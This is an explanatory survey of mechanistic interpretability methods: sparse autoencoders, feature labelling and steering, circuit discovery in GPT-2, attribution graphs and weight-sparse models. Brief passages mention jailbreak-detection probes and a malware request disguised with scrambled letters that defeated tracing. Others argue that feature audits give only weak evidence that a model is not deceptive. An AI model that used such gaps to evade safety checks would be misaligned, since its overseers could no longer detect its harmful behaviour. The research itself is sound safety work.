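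The penalty applies to the sum of the feature strengths, although the number of active features would be a more natural choice. Barez and colleagues explain that a count stays the same under almost any small adjustment, so it gives the training procedure no guidance. Penalising the sum, however, makes the strengths too low. Suppose that one feature is present at strength 1 and nothing else is. If the autoencoder assigns it strength f and the penalty has weight λ, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder assigns a strength of 0.9. Newer designs avoid this problem. A Top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any value above it unchanged.

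### Three directions in a plane

The layer with two neurons and three feature directions 120 degrees apart shows what an autoencoder can and cannot recover. Suppose the autoencoder has already found the right directions, and its encoder projects each activation onto them and sets negative results to zero.

| Features present at strength 1 | Activation | Strengths the encoder reports | Reconstruction |
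|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ₁ | 1, 0, 0 | φ₁ |
| 1 and 2 | φ₁ + φ₂ = −φ₃ | ½, ½, 0 | −½φ₃ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

With two features present, the halved strengths also make the reconstruction half as long as it should be. No other choice of weights would fix this. For the reading for feature 1 to stay at 1 whether or not feature 2 or feature 3 is also present, w₁ would have to be at right angles to both φ₂ and φ₃. In a plane, only the zero vector is at right angles to both, and with those weights the reading would never change.

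The second row is also ambiguous. The three directions add up to zero, so φ₁ + φ₂ = −φ₃, and the activation is the same whether features 1 and 2 are both present or feature 3 is present at strength −1. If the autoencoder allowed negative strengths and penalised their size, it would give the second reading, because the penalty is λ instead of 2λ. It gives the first only because ReLU rules out negative strengths. If the network used positive and negative strengths of one feature, say for past and future tense, the autoencoder would represent it as two features.

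Slower algorithms can search for the best combination for each activation separately, and in this example they would return strengths of 1, 1 and 0. Bricken and colleagues chose a weaker method partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model can't access. An encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so its ability to separate features should be similar to the model's.

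### Labels and steering

Training produces numbered directions without names. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how researchers usually name them. A second language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be in other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score.

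This kind of label depends only on which inputs activate the feature. Researchers use steering to check whether the feature also affects the output in a way that fits the label. In one example, Anthropic asked a model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, and it answered "Walk." When they held a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" at five times its highest normal activation, the model answered "Walk across the bridge". This is independent evidence, because the autoencoder's loss doesn't depend on what happens later in the network.

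### From 512 neurons to commercial models

Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model. Many features responded to the same content in several languages and in images, though the autoencoders had been trained only on text. There were features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Others concerned lying and the pursuit of power, but Templeton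 and colleagues cautioned that a model can represent lying without being deceptive. They thought they were still orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features but, as Ronge and colleagues note, did not say what would make a set complete.

Dictionaries are now ordinary research tools. Barez and colleagues list public collections for the open models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and researchers at OpenAI trained one on GPT-4. Barez and colleagues also describe several common defects. In a poorly tuned dictionary, between 10% and 50% of the features never or almost never activate. A general feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one does. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Features also split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries and often differ between training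 runs.

A language model's true features are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested sparse autoencoders on an artificial dataset built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. This is a poor result, though real activations may be easier or harder to decompose.

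### Comparisons with simpler methods

Another way to judge a dictionary is by whether it helps with a task people care about for other reasons. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

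The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few dictionary features to perform best on new prompts, because an ordinary linear probe, which can use any direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, could easily pick up accidental differences between the two groups. But the linear probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about 99.9% of the time. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap for single features.

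Perhaps this result means that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe found a useful mixture of many concepts, in which case the dictionary might be accurate but still unhelpful. Or perhaps the model has the concept and the autoencoder failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, but the result, together with other groups' failures, led them to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

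*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comparisons on many datasets. Simple methods did about as well as dictionaries, even where dictionaries had first looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers write that the dictionaries' early advantage disappeared whenever they looked harder for a strong alternative.

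A defender of dictionaries can reply that these tasks favour the probe. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so someone must already know what to look for, while a dictionary can show researchers something they had not thought of. In the DeepMind project, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison slightly understates what the dictionary contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues were also able to find flaws of this kind with simpler methods.

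There has also been technical progress. Matryoshka autoencoders encouraged Smith and colleagues because a modest change to the loss greatly reduced the gaps that specific features leave in general ones. DeepMind later released a second large collection of dictionaries, for its Gemma 3 models. But Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction at the same sparsity, the usual measure of progress, does not reliably make dictionaries more useful.

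### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues examined public dictionaries for Llama 3.1, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Their first results agreed with Anthropic's. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its response was stronger when a sentence was more closely related to coffee. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita without steering, and with coffee when they amplified the feature.

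A feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model then used words like "casket", whereas without the suppression it wrote "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

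Steering could also be erratic. The unmodified model's answer for its favourite sport was baseball. A small boost to the only tennis feature in layer 16 changed the answer to soccer, and it took twice the boost to get tennis. One feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. An average interpretability score can hide features like this because it gives the same weight to a feature that is nearly always active as to one that is active once in a million tokens. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting the scores by how often each feature is active. They also found that a modified sparsity penalty removes most of these very frequent features but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

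Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so they don't estimate how many labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use dictionaries for safety. They also think that features for strings of letters undermine the claim that autoencoders find human concepts. This last point seems too strong. The label was wrong, but a feature for "coff" is easy to understand once identified, and layer 29 is near the end of the model, where it has to select a particular next token.

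### A direction and what it stands for

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing inside a system that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Here the vehicle is a direction in activation space. Williams and colleagues recommend treating vehicles and contents as separate research questions. An autoencoder produces candidate vehicles, and the labelling procedure gives each one a tentative content. In the coffin example, the autoencoder found a direction with a consistent role, but the labelling procedure got its content wrong.

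What gives a vehicle one content and not another is an old problem. Something in the brain that is active whenever a cat is present might represent cats, or it might represent anything shaped like a cat. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly enough for an internal state R of a system to represent z:

1. R carries information about z.
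2. The system can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system's robust behaviour in relation to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. R plays a role in the mechanism for that behaviour.

The first condition uses a standard measure, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) is the average uncertainty about R and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. R carries information about z if the difference is above zero, so the condition is very easy to meet. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it, but to someone using it to find their way, it represents only the streets. The "coff" feature likewise carries information about coffee, because most words that begin with those letters concern coffee, but the model also uses it for coffins.

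Steering on prompts about coffee would not have revealed the mistake, because suppressing the feature should remove the word "coffee" whether the feature represents the drink or the letters. The funeral sentence was a better test because the two hypotheses predict different results for it. Most checks of a label consist of examples that fit the label, so they could easily miss an alternative like this one.

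A researcher who says that a model recommended coffee because its coffee feature was active is giving a representational explanation, which cites what an internal state stands for. Such explanations can cover many cases at once. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from different starting points and past different obstacles. An account of its muscles and nerves would differ each time, but the squirrel's representation of where the feeder is can explain all the successes. Similarly, a single feature might explain why a model answers correctly in three languages.

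Yetman's fourth condition makes this sort of explanation depend on mechanisms, because a direction that plays no part in producing the behaviour fails the condition, however well its activity matches a label.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a model represents everything it knows and computes as directions, each with one meaning that people can understand. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the model completely. Some plans for AI safety depend on the hypothesis, because they involve listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. The evidence from probes, steering and dictionaries supports only the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions.

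Barez and colleagues cite Lewis Smith, one of the DeepMind researchers, for the argument that features may emerge from circuits instead of existing as separate objects. Smith argues in part that there may be no fixed set of simple meanings. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds, so it is unclear whether a model should have one feature for dogs or hundreds. Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. Many programs count how often they have repeated a step, and nobody could work out the counter's purpose from the program's inputs. If a language model has such variables, the usual labelling procedure would probably fail on them.

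A larger dictionary is also not necessarily better. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with one entry for every activation in its training data would reconstruct them all perfectly but explain nothing. Less extreme versions are quite plausible. For example, a model that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, but a large dictionary might have nine, one for each combination.

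Smith's most important objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched through thousands of continuations and the first move led to better results. Some internal variable must record which move it chose, but the reason for the choice is spread over the whole search and need not be represented by any direction. Likewise, a network might always move knights correctly because it has many small heuristics that together amount to the rule, even though it has no feature for the rule itself.

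All this suggests that features are not always computational primitives, the basic variables of the algorithm a network carries out. These primitives are difficult to find even in very small networks. In one network that only adds numbers the way hours add on a clock, researchers first described the MLP as multiplying sines and cosines, and later found that it approximates an integral.

The best reply is that a feature can be useful without being a primitive. Software testers often divide a program's possible inputs into groups that they expect it to treat the same way, then test one example from each. The dictionary with nine coloured shapes groups inputs in a similar way. If the model treats all red circles alike, "red circle" is a good category for predicting its behaviour, whether or not the model has a variable for it. This reply is weaker for unfamiliar inputs. If the data contained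 no green triangles, the dictionary would have no entry for them, but a model with separate variables for colour and shape might still handle them easily.

An incomplete feature dictionary is enough for many purposes. A researcher who finds a feature for deception and shows that it affects the output has learned something about the model. Failing to find such a feature is only weak evidence that the model does not deceive, because the dictionary may have missed it or the model may deceive without one. Plans to certify a model as safe by going through a list of its features depend on the strong hypothesis that features account for all of the model's computation, which is probably false.

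### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a complete and correctly labelled dictionary would not show how the model computes its features. For example, knowing that a model has an Arabic feature explains little about how it recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to the alphabet alone or to grammar as well, and these would require very different computations.

A dictionary also doesn't show how the model uses its features. Templeton and colleagues gave their model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and found active features for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals. These look like the steps of an inference. Ronge and colleagues object that the experiment showed only that the features were active, not that one led to another. How active a feature is poorly predicts how much ablating it changes the output. A rough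 estimate of the feature's effect on the output is a much better predictor. To study how features affect one another, researchers connect them in a graph.

A dictionary also leaves a reconstruction error, the part of the activation that it does not capture. Smith and colleagues found that this error contains information. They trained a linear probe to detect harmful requests from the reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probe did almost as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but on new kinds its score was 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower after the dictionary was trained further on chat. The dictionary was therefore missing something in the model that helps identify unfamiliar harmful requests. It could be a feature that the autoencoder never learned, or something that is not a direction.

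## What a circuit graph explains

A circuit graph shows which parts of a network influence which others as it performs a task. In some graphs the nodes are dictionary features, but the best-known circuit in a language model consists of attention heads, which are part of the model's design and so don't have to be discovered.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it scores "Mary", the indirect object, higher than "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it does this. They generated similar sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the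 right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

A simple procedure would solve the task: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do roughly this. They started at the output and worked backwards with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so a large effect could come through any of the later heads. Path patching changes the head's output only for a chosen recipient, such as the final logits or one later head. The substituted activation comes from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

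With the logits as the recipient, three heads clearly raised the logit difference. Their attention from the last word to the right name averaged 59%. They also copied what they attended to. Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads Name Movers.

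They then asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary". An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to, and it attends most where the key best matches the query. Path patching into the Name Movers' queries led to four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). When Wang and colleagues patched these, the Name Movers paid more attention to "John". Repeating the procedure led to heads that detect the repetition of "John". The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

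| Class | Where it attends in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Copies information about "John" one place forward |
| Induction | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Duplicate Token | From the second "John" to the first | Signals the same thing by a shorter route |
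| S-Inhibition | From the last word to the second "John" | Reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | Varies from head to head | Takes over when the Name Movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they ablated all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads compensated. They suspect that these backups arise from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favours models that can work without them. They also speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

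### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit C in a model M. They write F(C) for the average logit difference when they ablate every head outside the circuit, setting each head's output to its average over sentences with unrelated names. They never ablate the MLPs in these tests.

1. Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
2. Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
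3. Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K such that also removing v from "C without K" changes F considerably.

Completeness is needed because a model can have redundant circuits. Suppose a model M has two identical circuits for a task, and either is enough. A circuit C that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing of C, while M can still do the task. The third criterion also allows for redundancy, since removing a head that has a backup affects performance only once the backup has been removed.

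The circuit scored well on faithfulness, recovering 87% of the full model's logit difference. Every head passed the test for minimality, though some changed the result by only about 1%. The completeness result depended on how hard the researchers looked for a counterexample. When they removed a random set of heads K, or a whole class of heads, from both the circuit and the model, the two stayed close. When they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as much as the entire logit difference.

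They also tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but the simpler circuit was easier to show to be incomplete. Someone comparing the two on faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the worse explanation.

The circuit helped predict a mistake. It identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name rose from less than 1% to 23%. When the extra sentence instead mentioned John, the name already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

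The MLPs are a larger gap in the explanation. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these later MLPs made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit relies on computations it doesn't describe.

### Automated search and statistical tests

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm that checks the edges of the network's computational graph one by one and deletes those that matter little for the task. Researchers often judge such algorithms by whether they recover circuits already found by hand, so the evaluation depends on how good those circuits are.

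Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined six circuits that researchers use as benchmarks. Two came from small transformers that a compiler had built to run a known program, so the right answer was certain. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Each circuit faced three strict tests:

1. Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse.
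2. Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an example should reveal nothing about how well the full model did.
3. Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. A circuit of induction heads passed only the second and third, and a circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code passed only the third. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a circuit that completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

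These tests are demanding, and the circuits were still far from arbitrary. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of its edges, and about half of the edges in the circuit for years, without making either circuit less faithful. This is compatible with the earlier finding that every head matters, because a necessary head can have unnecessary connections.

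The damage caused by ablating a circuit depends partly on the ablation method. For the same two circuits, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit when the replacement activations came from an altered sentence, but not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that this damage, though commonly used as evidence, is not enough to establish a circuit's quality.

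### What passes along an edge

A graph of attention heads shows where each head reads and which later heads it influences, but usually not what information passes between them. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes this problem in terms of a head's two jobs, choosing where to attend and moving information from there. A plot can show directly where a head attends. The information it moves is a dense vector, and nothing in training makes the vector's coordinates correspond to anything a person could name.

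A circuit graph doesn't show what information one head passes to another. Researchers can find out with further experiments, but they have to guess the answer first. Wang and colleagues thought that the S-Inhibition Heads might receive either the repeated name or its position in the sentence. Altering the position information in the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the position reduced it by less than 8% as much. So the induction and duplicate-token heads pass on a pointer to the name's first occurrence, not the name itself.

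### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs whose nodes already have candidate meanings. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and treated each feature at each token position as a node. They also included the autoencoders' reconstruction error, 1–15% of the variance, as a node so that the graph accounted for the whole activation.

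To decide which nodes matter, they compare two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output of interest, m, is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model processes the first input but the node takes its value from the second:

effect = m(first input, node set to its value on the second) − m(first input)

A dictionary has too many features to run the model separately for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying the change in each node's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes as that activation starts to change. The estimate can be wrong when m doesn't change at a steady rate. Suppose that m = ReLU(a − 1) and the node's activation a goes from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Marks and colleagues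 therefore average the gradient at ten points between the two activations. In this example, the gradient is 1 at half of the points and 0 at the rest, so the average is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the true effect of 1.

Faithfulness on subject-verb agreement was measured as the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers, where zero is the performance with every node set to its average value. On average across four sentence types, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Ablating a few feature nodes was enough to destroy the ability, compared with hundreds of neurons.

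This comparison is less decisive than it looks. An error node is a whole vector containing everything the dictionary missed, and removing the residual-stream error nodes badly disrupted the model. The comparison may also have used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, but coordinates that no non-linear function acts on are a rather arbitrary choice of unit. Arora and colleagues used neurons inside the MLPs and could control agreement with about a hundred of them.

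The graphs were still readable. For sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", some features first detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the end of the clause about the managers. The model carries the subject's number forward to that point, where further features promote a matching verb. But to get a graph small enough to label by hand, the researchers kept only 86 nodes, which explained 21% of the performance.

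Marks and colleagues then put a circuit to practical use. They trained a classifier on top of the model to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Nothing in the data showed which difference the classifier was meant to learn. Its circuit had 67 features. A person read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession (for example, features that promote words associated with women), and the researchers ablated those. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

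| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablating them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The comparison unfairly favored the neurons, because the researchers chose them using the balanced data. They had wanted to choose neurons by interpreting them, as they did with the features, but could make sense of almost none. The experiment needed both the circuit, which reduced a very large dictionary to 67 candidates, and the features' meanings, which allowed a person to decide which candidates to remove.

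### Transcoders and attribution graphs

At least one MLP usually sits between two features, and its non-linear functions make one feature's influence on another depend on everything else that is present. A transcoder avoids this problem because it predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself. The transcoder's features can therefore replace the MLP's neurons.

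Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones. With hₗ for the residual stream at layer l, the features' strengths aₗ and the predicted output ŷₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗhₗ), and ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

where the E and D matrices come from training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, their largest transcoder had 30 million features.

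Replacing every MLP with the transcoder produces a substitute model. For an 18-layer research model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues make two adjustments for each prompt. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. They also run the original model, copy its attention patterns and the scaling factors it uses to normalise activations, and hold both fixed.

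The adjusted substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This is no evidence for the graph, because the error nodes would also make up the difference for a very bad transcoder. The advantage is that everything between two features is now linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the total input to t is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The resulting attribution graph describes one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs.

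Around a hundred features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then group nodes with similar roles by hand. For example, three features might respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but if the model is forming an acronym, all that matters is that each passes on a "D".

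Addition is a good example of what the edges contribute. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one set of features works out the last digit while others estimate the rough size of the sum. Between the features for the two numbers and those for the answer are "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. There is a mathematical reason for this middle step. A feature's total input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second. If p(x, y) is that total, then

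p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to exceed its threshold. But then at least one term on the right exceeds it too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. So no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, and the model has to use something like the lookup features first.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by suppressing or amplifying features in that model. In one addition problem, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to 9 in the last digit while keeping the same rough estimate. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92. More generally, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured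 effects of ablation. Disturbances had similar effects in the substitute model and the original one layer later, but the effects diverged increasingly in later layers.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they appear. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) keep the attention patterns fixed during the intervention, so the original model cannot respond by attending elsewhere. They also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. In some layers, the method guarantees that the features will change as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore rely most on how the intervention affects the model's final output.

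### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might just have learned to associate "Dallas", "state" and "capital" with "Austin".

The graph contains the first route, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the two routes seem to coexist.

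The researchers then suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing Dallas weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

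In the most specific test, the researchers took the California features that are active when the prompt mentions Oakland instead of Dallas. On the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had not helped produce the original answer, replacing them should not have changed it to the new state's capital. For places that are not US states, the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

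This is much better evidence than the list of active features for the sentence about Kobe Bryant, but it only supports a claim about this prompt. In principle, the fixed weights between transcoder features could provide a single graph that covers every prompt. In practice, there are millions of features, and two that are never active together can have a large weight between them that has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues got readable general graphs mainly by restricting them to a narrow subject such as addition.

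Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these cases the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. Their published examples are the successes, including a poem whose rhyme the model seems to choose in advance. In one failure, the prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

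More worryingly, a graph can look clear but be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose real circuit was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still produce the correct output. The usual sparsity penalties can encourage this. If A leads to B and B leads to C, one early feature that writes the results of both steps incurs a smaller penalty than a separate feature for each. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related effect in their own graphs, where the average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

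In the Dallas example, this bias makes the two-step route more credible, because the method tends to remove intermediate steps rather than invent them. The shortcut is harder to trust because this bias would produce that kind of path.

### Why the model attends where it does

Because the attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it does not show why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph explains this by an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but leaves out the important part, that a head attended to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". Researchers who study individual heads can explain this, so here the feature graph explains less than their approach does. Similarly, when the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World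 War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

In principle, features can also explain attention. The score that decides how much a head attends from one position to another is hᵀWg, where h and g are the vectors at the two positions and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If each vector is a sum of features, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … and g ≈ β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + …, then the score is a sum of terms

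αᵢβⱼ(φᵢᵀWφⱼ)

with one term for each pair of features. A large term might show that the head attends because "needs a name" at one position matches "is a name" at another. But a hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs, for every head and every pair of positions.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of this kind to attribution graphs. Researchers at OpenAI regard this as progress but say it usually does not lead to simple circuits, because the relevant behaviour is spread over many heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a way to find, without training a dictionary, the features that queries and keys match on. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools, released a version of circuit tracing that includes attention, developed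 by the group OpenMOSS.

Such methods are not yet standard. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that also process images, *DifFRACT* (2026) extends them to a model that generates images, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses them to study probes. All three keep the attention patterns fixed.

### Models trained to have small circuits

All these methods try to simplify a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron then has very few connections, so training has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

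They wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. A node is very small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge is a single weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

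One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP is positive for both kinds of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the end of the string, where it determines the output. Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains why the head attends where it does.

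Studying a second circuit led the researchers to predict a mistake they had not expected. The model must close a list with two brackets if the list is inside another list, and with one otherwise. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average depends on length as well as nesting. Two open brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and it did fail on long nested lists. So did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

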